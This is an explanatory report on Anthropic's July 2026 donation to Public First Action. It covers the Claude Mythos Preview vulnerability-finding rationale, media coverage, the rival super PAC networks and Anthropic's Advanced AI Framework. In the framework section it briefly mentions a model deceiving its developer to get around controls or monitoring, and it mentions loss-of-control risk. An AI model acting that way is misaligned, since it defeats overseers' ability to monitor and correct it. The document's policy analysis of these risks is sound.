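# Claude Mythos and Anthropic's $40 Million in AI Policy Funding

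## The July 2026 donation and the groups involved

In July 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic had given the group the same amount in February, so its donations totaled $40 million. Anthropic (2026) dated the announcement 21 July. Most news outlets reported it a day later, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) dated the release itself 22 July.

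To explain why it was donating again, Anthropic cited the danger posed by one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws in widely used software. In the same announcement, it said that laws requiring AI companies to be open about their safety work no longer went far enough, and it called for binding rules. Anthropic was funding a campaign for AI regulation fifteen weeks before the US midterm elections. How to interpret the donation depends partly on which organizations were involved and what US law allows each of them to do with money.

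### Public First Action and its committees

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched Public First Action in late 2025. According to Reuters, they meant it to counter Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that generally opposes strict AI regulation. When it made its first gift, Anthropic (2026) said it expected Public First Action to pursue more openness from the companies that build the most powerful models, a strong federal framework for governing AI, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks.

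The group is legally a 501(c)(4), named after the paragraph of the US tax code that exempts "social welfare" organisations from income tax. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows such organisations to make lobbying for legislation their main activity and to do some election work as a secondary activity. They don't have to publish their donors' names, so critics call them "dark money" groups. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* applies the term to Public First Action, pointing out the irony that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies keeps its own donors anonymous.

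The public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them. In April it was the group's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Carson has since said that employees of other AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, have also given. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that figure and cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. On those numbers, Anthropic had supplied a little under a quarter of the money before its July donation and under two-fifths after it. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by the technology industry, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check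 it because most of the other donors are unnamed.

A super PAC, by contrast, is a type of political action committee (PAC), an organisation that raises money to spend on elections and reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, provided it makes only "independent expenditures". These are payments for advertising and other campaigning that openly urges people to vote for or against a candidate. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. It must also disclose its donors, but if a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the name of the 501(c)(4), whose own donors can remain anonymous.

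Public First Action works with three super PACs. Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart, supports Republicans; Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson, supports Democrats; and Public First PAC is bipartisan. Reuters counted only two, and may have left out Public First PAC because it mostly funds another of the three. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

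Press accounts have also blurred these distinctions. Reuters wrote that the committees had "donated to" several candidates, but super PACs may only spend on a candidate's behalf, not donate to one. In February, Semafor called Public First Action itself a super PAC in the headline *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic gave both $20 million gifts to the 501(c)(4) and says the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election.

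Anthropic and its staff also make political contributions separate from the $40 million. In April the company set up AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that can give directly to candidates of both parties. It is funded by voluntary employee contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Individual staff have also given to the Public First committees, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

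### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the super PAC on the other side. Its backers are technology executives and investors who want fast AI development under lighter rules. They include Greg Brockman, the president of Anthropic's rival OpenAI; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; and the AI search company Perplexity.

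The $125 million usually cited for Leading the Future is the committee's own count of what it raised in the second half of 2025, including money raised by affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The super PAC itself reported $50.3 million to the FEC, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Nearly all of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Brockman, his wife, and Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

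The two networks have a similar structure. Leading the Future funds two other super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Its network also includes a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which, like Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed traces this structure to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and backed friendly candidates in both parties.

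At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in hand, even after sending $20 million to its affiliates, while the three Public First super PACs held about $2.1 million between them. Those figures exclude any money held by the nonprofits. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put Public First Action's spending so far at $20 million, against the $80 million it said it had raised, so the group probably had much more available than its committees' balances suggest. Leading the Future had by then spent more than $24 million on primary races, so the gap between the two groups' spending was smaller than their reputations suggested.

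Their sharpest disagreement is over preemption. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that the override can be explicit in a statute or implied. In the AI debate, preemption means proposals for Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard. This matters a great deal to AI companies because Congress has passed no general AI safety law, while states such as California and New York have passed their own. If Congress overrode those laws and put little in their place, developers would face fewer rules. The Senate voted down one attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the episode made preemption a central question in policymaking.

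Leading the Future wants a single national framework, while Public First Action defends the state laws and has fought efforts to override them. Carson told CNBC, however, that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "then preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Anthropic similarly opposes preemption unless Congress enacts something stronger than what the states have. Leading the Future denies being against state laws and cites its support for New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for AI developers.

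The history of that act roughly shows where the two groups differ. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped lead a stricter version of the bill. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, bringing both closer to California's. Leading the Future then supported the finished law and spent about $8 million opposing Bores when he ran for Congress. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent heavily to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. CNBC called the policy gap between the groups more nuanced than "pro" or "anti" regulation, which seems right, since they disagreed about how demanding the rules should be and which level of government should write them.

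### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Two computer security terms recur throughout the dispute. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is called a zero-day if the software's makers do not yet know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. To turn a vulnerability into an exploit, someone has to work out how to trigger the flaw and get something useful from it, which sometimes means combining several flaws that are each of little use alone. A count of vulnerabilities may therefore include some that never lead to a working attack.

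Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model, whose skill at hacking came from a broader ability to write and reason about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave this as its reason for not putting the model on general sale, because attackers could use the same skills and it did not yet have safeguards that would reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical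 software also got access. They were meant to find and repair the flaws in their own systems before people with worse intentions got models of similar ability. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage for the work.

Mythos Preview is easy to confuse with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a later model that Anthropic released together in June. Fable 5 went on general sale with added safeguards. Separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic at first offered it only to the Glasswing partners, as a replacement for Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and charged less than half the price.

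Journalists often write just "Mythos" for any of these. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), for example, refers to Mythos 5. The July donation announcement names Mythos Preview, the April model, and mentions neither of its successors. Anthropic has since continued both lines, beginning with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered their release in September.

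### Timeline

- Late 2025: Carson and Stewart launched Public First Action.
- 12 February 2026: Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to the group.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- 10 June: Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal one, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported the next day. At about the same time it published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises.
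- 12 June: The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, and said in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available.
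- 26 June: The department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers got it back on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).
- 21 July: Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift to Public First Action.
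- 3 November: US voters went to the polls in the midterm elections.

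## What Anthropic's statement said about Mythos, and how the press reported it

Anthropic's July announcement discusses Mythos in three sentences under the heading "Why now?", right after a general remark that AI models keep improving quickly. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It then reminded readers of the model's limited release through Project Glasswing and warned that "in the wrong hands, models like this could threaten" the systems the country depends on, from hospitals to the energy grid.

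Mythos Preview is the announcement's only concrete example of what had happened since February to justify another $20 million. Everything else Anthropic wrote there about danger is general.

Anthropic worded the warning fairly carefully. "Models like this" includes models that other developers might build, and "could" makes the sentence a forecast. Anthropic did not report that anyone had used Mythos Preview in an attack, or that the model had found flaws in hospital or power-grid equipment. Hospitals and power companies are presumably at risk because they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, but Anthropic didn't say so. It also didn't say how many of the flaws its partners had fixed or how many an attacker could turn into a working exploit, both of which matter a lot in judging how worried to be.

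### Anthropic's other reasons

Several of the reasons in the announcement do not depend on Mythos. One is the pace of AI progress. Another is that governments are slow and need time to build the capacity to handle powerful AI, so Anthropic wanted them to start immediately. Anthropic also expects AI to bring benefits such as faster drug discovery, longer lives and a century of scientific progress in a decade, but it argued that people will get these only if they are protected against the risks first.

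The argument about foreign rivals has even less to do with software flaws. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its democratic allies have a "tenuous" lead in AI, and referred readers to its own paper, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. It wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Although Anthropic did not make the connection, distillation is relevant to the Mythos argument because a hostile government that copied such a model would be an obvious case of it falling into the wrong hands.

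Anthropic's reasoning for funding Public First Action, an advocacy group, was roughly that models are gaining dangerous abilities fast, that laws requiring openness can't contain the danger by themselves, that governments therefore need binding powers over the most powerful models, and that politicians will act sooner if the subject gets more attention. It described the donation as one way to "raise the salience" of the debate. Mythos supports the first of these claims, and a reader could accept that claim while doubting any of the others. Public First Action does not repair software, so a company worried only about vulnerabilities could have spent another $20 million on Project Glasswing instead.

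### What changed since February

Anthropic published its first donation statement on 12 February, almost eight weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. The statement is a useful comparison because in it Anthropic argued for much the same cause without referring to the model.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Example of fast progress | New models kept beating Anthropic's hiring test for software engineers | Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities |
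| Dangers | Automated cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, AI systems acting outside their users' control | Threats to critical systems such as hospitals and the energy grid; "catastrophic harm" in general |
| Why politicians should act | 69% of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI; opponents have "vast resources" | Governments need time to prepare |
| Main request | Transparency, with targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks | Binding rules, because transparency is not enough |
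| State laws | Opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts something stronger | Support for new state transparency laws; nothing on preemption |
| Foreign rivals | Export controls on AI chips | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation |
| Use of the money | No restriction mentioned | No use to influence any candidate's election |

In February, Anthropic had already written that people were using AI to automate cyberattacks, and it named these attacks as one of the two nearest-term dangers that needed targeted rules. Mythos gave the company a much better illustration of that danger. The February example, a hiring test that successive models defeated, showed that AI had become good at programming, but it wasn't frightening. Thousands of serious flaws in the software that most people use every day are.

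Anthropic was using the Mythos example before it announced the second gift. By June its general policy page cited Mythos Preview alongside an actual case of misuse, a late-2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic said it had disrupted and called the first reported "AI-orchestrated" one. The policy page described the vulnerabilities as "previously unknown", while the July announcement called them "high-severity", which is a separate claim about how much damage they could do. The July announcement does not mention the espionage campaign, which is a little surprising because real attackers using AI would seem to be more direct evidence of the danger of AI in the wrong hands than a model Anthropic had kept away from them.

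The largest change is in what Anthropic asked for. In February it put transparency first among its priorities and stressed that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. By July it held that "transparency alone is insufficient" and wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose fines, and in the worst cases slow or block a model's release. The February list already included some targeted regulation, so this was only a partial reversal. Anthropic said it was going further because the most powerful models were advancing so fast. Mythos Preview is the only evidence of that speed in the July text, so it matters more to the argument than the three sentences about it might suggest.

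In July, Anthropic no longer mentioned AI systems escaping their users' control, biological weapons, or the effects of AI on jobs and children, and it dropped the polling it had used in February. It also dropped a passage saying that the policies were not for its own benefit, would bring more scrutiny to companies like Anthropic, and were not an attempt to hold back smaller developers. Although critics accuse the company of wanting rules that suit itself, it did not defend its motives in July, and it called its own Advanced AI Framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date".

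The sentence about elections was also new, although Anthropic had already restricted the first gift. Many people had expected that gift to pay for political advertising. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that it could not, quoting a company spokesperson who said Anthropic had barred its use to influence federal elections. The July announcement applied the restriction to both gifts and extended the wording to state and local office. Whether the $40 million still counts as election spending under these terms is a separate question.

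### What Anthropic left out

The most striking omission is the government order of June. Fable 5 had been back on sale for about three weeks when Anthropic made the announcement, and the episode was still in the news. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a Washington Examiner report of 16 July on Dario Amodei's personal gift, carried a video about the end of the controls. According to the caption, the government lifted them after Anthropic added more safeguards.

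The US government had just restricted two of Anthropic's models, but the company did not mention this, even though it was asking for governments to have a way to slow or block dangerous models. Anthropic could have used the episode to argue that officials need clear legal procedures, and an opponent could have used it to argue that they already have enough power. Anthropic instead cited its own decision in April to limit a model's release.

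Anthropic also did not mention Leading the Future, the rival super PAC, in its July announcement. It had not named the group in February either, but its line about "vast resources" flowing to organisations on the other side was a fairly clear reference. In July, Anthropic dropped that reference and did not mention that Public First Action has an opponent.

Anthropic also did not name a bill it wanted passed or a candidate it favored. It did call on "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against the risks. The announcement rules out using the money to elect anyone, but in addressing candidates, Anthropic was hoping to influence what people running for office would promise. That is different from influencing whether they win, but it is not entirely separate from the election.

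### How news outlets reported the gift

Axios gave Mythos the most prominence. It reported that Anthropic had doubled its giving because of the dangers of ever stronger AI models, "including its own Mythos model". This is a fair paraphrase. Axios' phrase "driven by" is a little firmer than anything Anthropic wrote, but Anthropic did set out its reasons under the heading "Why now?", and "including" keeps Mythos as one example among several powerful models. Axios shortened the name to "Mythos", which a reader in late July could easily have taken to mean Mythos 5. The rest of its report was mostly about the midterms, covering the super PACs linked to Public First Action and the large amount of cash that Leading the Future had available.

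Reuters did not mention Mythos or give any other reason for the gift. It described Public First Action as a lobbying organisation and the donation as Anthropic's latest move to influence US policy. It used federal election records to show which candidates the linked committees had supported, among them Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican, and Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio. Reuters also quoted the company's statement that the money could not influence elections, and explained that a tax-exempt group like this one may run issue advertisements, which focus on a political topic and do not ask viewers to vote for anyone. Leaving out Anthropic's reasons seems defensible in a short news story, because a donor's explanation of its own motives is harder to check than public election records.

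The Wall Street Journal treated the gift mainly as a political event, judging by the summary in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. The Journal noted that Leading the Future's position on AI is close to the White House's and that the new money could restart Anthropic's quarrel with the administration. It also reported critics' claims that the company wants regulation to hinder competitors, and that Amodei is hypocritical to warn about AI while continuing to improve Anthropic's models. Amodei and the company replied that their concern is genuine.

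PYMNTS did not name Mythos in its article, and it explained Anthropic's thinking by quoting the passage about transparency no longer being sufficient. Its summary did mention "security concerns", but these were the government's explanation for the brief shutdown of two Anthropic models and were unrelated to Anthropic's argument. In the same passage, PYMNTS mentioned that the military had labelled Anthropic a security risk, which led the company to take legal action.

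This makes it easy to confuse separate stories. Anthropic was worried that criminals or hostile states might use a model like Mythos Preview to attack other people's software. The Commerce Department was worried about foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The military's complaint was about Anthropic itself. Anthropic did not write that it gave $20 million because officials had found something wrong with Mythos, but a reader who skimmed the coverage could think so.

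The July reports were more careful than the February ones about where the money was going. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) put candidates in its headline, although the article correctly named an advocacy group as the recipient. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) introduced the first gift by describing super PACs that were raising millions to sway voters. Courtney Rozen, who covered both donations for Reuters, presented the first in the context of the AI industry's expected role as a major spender in the midterms. In July, Axios and Reuters still wrote about the elections, but both reported that Anthropic had ruled out using its gifts to influence them. Anthropic's clarification in April and the sentence near the top of its July announcement probably explain much of the difference.

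"Security concerns about Mythos" is therefore a reasonable short summary of Anthropic's stated reason, with two corrections. First, Anthropic said it was concerned about AI models getting more powerful quickly, and gave Mythos Preview as an example. Its February statement shows that it was willing to give the same amount to the same group, and to warn about cyberattacks while doing so, before it could point to Mythos in public. Second, Anthropic was concerned about how well Mythos Preview worked, and the faults at issue were in other people's software rather than in the model.

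Still, Anthropic chose the heading and gave Mythos as its only example, when it could have cited the espionage campaign, the polling or its opponents' money. If journalists and readers got the impression that Mythos was the reason for the second donation, they were following the company's emphasis.

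## Anthropic's case for binding rules, and the rules it asked for

The July announcement gives little reasoning, but Dario Amodei had given much more about six weeks earlier in an essay titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the same title as Anthropic's policy page. He published the essay together with the Advanced AI Framework. Close readers could have expected the July gift, because Amodei wrote that the company intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for the proposals it was releasing, and he thanked Brad Carson, the co-founder of Public First Action, for commenting on drafts.

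### The argument

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Models can pick up dangerous abilities from general progress, even if nobody trains them for it.
2. When one developer has a model with such an ability, others will soon have one too, and some of them may not hold it back.
3. A developer's voluntary restraint binds nobody else.
4. Legislation is slow, so governments have to start work before the harm happens.
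5. Publishing a model's risks does not stop its developer from releasing it.

If all five are true, governments need legal power over the release of the most capable models, and they need to start creating it now.

Mythos Preview is Anthropic's evidence that dangerous abilities can arise as a by-product. In April the company attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability with code. AI developers rely on "scaling laws", which predict how much a model's general ability will grow with more computing power, and Amodei wrote in his essay that over a decade of evidence now supports them. In four years, models went from struggling to write a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If hacking skill comes with coding skill, a developer can't avoid it by leaving hacking out of the training plan, unless it accepts a model that is worse at coding.

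Amodei called Mythos Preview "perhaps the most emblematic example" of AI's power and risks. He predicted that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from models acting on their own might not be far behind. Those predictions are less certain than the claim about hacking. Scaling laws can be used to forecast general improvement, but not which dangerous skill will appear next or when. Hacking is also unusually close to what AI companies are already trying to build, whereas making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. But the premise is only that such abilities can emerge this way, and one clear case is enough to show that.

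The claim about other developers depends on how long a lead lasts. In November Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Parekh reported in *AI* (2026) that Amodei put the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. On those estimates, a model that one company keeps from the public in April could have several rivals by the following spring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Even a fairly responsible company can end up in one if it expects its competitors to release first.

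Amodei sees some value in voluntary restraint. Anthropic's founding theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that one company can raise standards across the industry by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says, for example, that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and a company that feels no pressure from recruits or customers can ignore the example. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview didn't oblige anyone else to withhold a similar model.

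Voluntary rules are easier to change than statutes, an advantage Amodei acknowledged in a footnote to the June essay. Drawing on his experience with Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, he wrote that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort is likely to go to items that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy when that happens. But it can also rewrite the policy when following it becomes expensive, which is roughly why someone might want a statute anyway.

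Amodei compared the slow pace of lawmaking to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army threatens his forest. Congress can take several years to act, but Amodei expects AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two. He worried that even the steps policymakers had begun to take were at least a year behind.

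Anthropic itself used to argue for holding off on detailed rules. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so such rules would probably have targeted the wrong things. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's 2024 attempt to legislate on catastrophic AI risks, for the same reason. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the disclosures to provide evidence for more precise rules later.

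By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived and that "now the risks are clearly here". The case for acting therefore concerns a fairly narrow period, after a danger becomes visible and before it does serious damage. Anthropic (2026) made the same point at the end of its framework, warning that waiting for perfect policy means "having none during a critical period". Mythos is Amodei's main evidence that this period has begun.

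Almost by definition, a law that only requires transparency can't stop a release. A developer could publish tests showing that its new model helps attackers break into hospitals, release the model that afternoon, and still comply. Bad publicity might deter the developer, and the published tests might help a court or legislature later, but no official could order the developer to stop. Amodei preferred to compare AI regulation to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency responsible for aircraft safety. He wanted the most capable AI models to go through technical testing, as airplanes do, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

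Amodei is not enthusiastic about regulation in general. In the same essay, he worried that medical regulators would be too slow and too sceptical to cope with a flood of good new drugs discovered with AI. He also stopped short of the strictest rules for AI itself, a position he held for about three months. He wrote that a time might come when the most powerful systems resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

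The five premises support some kind of legal power over dangerous models, but they don't settle how much power, which companies it should cover or who should hold it. Someone could accept all five and still disagree with Anthropic's answers to those questions.

### Who and what the framework covers

Those answers are in the Advanced AI Framework, a 19-page document written mainly for the US federal government. The first part lists duties for AI developers, and the second lists public investments to make biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Anthropic described these as near-term steps and said it was more confident about some than others.

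The duties apply only to a company that meets two conditions. It must develop models whose training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university that trained a model above the FLOP threshold on a grant would be exempt, as would a rich software company that builds only smaller models. A start-up with no sales and a $2 billion research budget would be covered if its models passed the threshold.

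Computing power is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it is a rough guide to danger. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less computation to train over time, and suggested that a threshold based on abilities might eventually make more sense. A government body that the framework calls "the Agency" would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

The framework concentrates on four categories of catastrophic risk:

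- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen any of the other three

Anthropic chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because the most advanced models could plausibly enable it soon. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage", and recommends keeping the definition in line with SB 53, California's transparency law. The framework doesn't cover child safety or consumer protection, which Anthropic would leave to the states.

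### What developers would have to disclose

The disclosure duties come to four kinds of document.

| Document | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Always in force, with yearly certification that the company follows it | How the company tests for each risk and decides on development and release; which executive is accountable |
| System card | On the general release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than earlier ones | Test methods and results; abilities, limits and observed behaviour; effect on the company's overall risk |
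| Risk report | At least every six months | Relevant abilities across the company's models; how they could lead to harm; protections; the risk that remains |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or facts that point to one | Sent to the government and exempt from public-records laws |

California and New York already required safety frameworks and system cards. According to Anthropic's summary, the regular risk reports and outside evaluators go beyond those laws.

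The risk report is probably the most demanding of the four. It would have to cover every model the company offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. Companies could remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they would have to say what kind of material they had removed. The redacted report should still let an outsider follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the company knows.

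Critical safety incidents include the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and most of what a thief would need to run a copy. They also include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the danger.

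Finding thousands of flaws in other companies' software would not be an incident under this definition. A restricted release like Mythos Preview's would not require a system card either, because that requirement applies only once a model is generally available. The public would learn about such a model mainly from the next risk report, up to six months later.

### Outside evaluators and security

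Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposed that, within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer should regularly engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the risk report, stating whether the information was adequate, the analysis rigorous and the redactions justified, and whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to keep confidential information secret, but could otherwise publish criticisms of the report or of the developer's conduct during the review.

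A company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, a problem Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that none would depend on a single client, and making their staff wait before taking jobs at companies they had examined. Most of these measures are optional in the framework, but it has a firmer requirement that evaluators certify their independence.

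Anthropic conceded that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not exist yet. It wanted governments to help create one with standards, money and possibly licences, and thought a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

The evaluator examines the models, reviews the company's risk assessment and gives a public opinion. Unlike the FAA system Amodei used as a comparison, the framework does not require a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model.

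The security duties are meant to prevent theft, another way a developer could lose control of a dangerous model. Developers would have to protect the whole environment in which they build and run models, against insiders as well as outside attackers. They would describe this protection publicly in general terms and give the Agency the details on request. They would also hire or assign people to attack their defenses, and tell the Agency what kinds of weaknesses these people found and how far repairs had progressed. Evaluators with access to less protected versions of a model would need comparable security, because a thief could otherwise steal the model from them.

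### Penalties and the power to block

The framework would prohibit companies from making intentionally false or materially misleading safety statements, and would protect employees who report problems in good faith. The Agency could seek civil penalties from a company that failed to run required tests, publish its safety framework or report an incident. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue, though Anthropic did not propose a percentage. Scaling by revenue makes sense because a fixed fine that matters to a company just over the threshold might be trivial for one earning a hundred times as much.

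Anthropic was more tentative about blocking models. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, then offered a range of options and suggested that governments could begin with a lighter approach. In the version it described most fully, the Agency reviews the published documents and looks for any of four violations:

- The company has not completed or published the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations.
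- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

If the Agency found a violation, it could seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the company had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of a model already on the market.

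Three optional safeguards would limit the Agency's power. The first would require it to sue, so that a court would impose the remedy, with temporary measures or a fast-tracked case if a catastrophe were imminent. The second would require it to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. The third would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of a model's danger.

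If the Agency's experts thought a model was dangerous, but the developer and its evaluator had both reported that it was safe, the Agency could not act unless it found fault with the paperwork or with the evaluator's independence, qualifications or access. This limit protects companies from officials who dislike them, but it also makes the Agency's blocking power depend on how good the evaluators are. Anthropic presented the safeguards as parts to be "mixed and matched", so a government could choose different ones.

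### State laws and resilience to cyberattacks

Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state AI laws unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace state law only on the specific functions it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor. Complying with the federal rules would not give a company immunity from lawsuits.

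This question was under debate when Anthropic published the framework. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A law on roughly those terms would fail Anthropic's test unless its federal requirements also included independent evaluation and real enforcement.

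In the second part of the framework, Anthropic acknowledges that rules for developers can't do everything. It expects AI-assisted hacking to spread "well beyond the handful of developers" that the rules would cover, so it wants to make potential victims harder to attack, whoever built the attacker's model. It also argues that the most important defenses take years to build and can't be created in the middle of a crisis. For biological threats, these defenses include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

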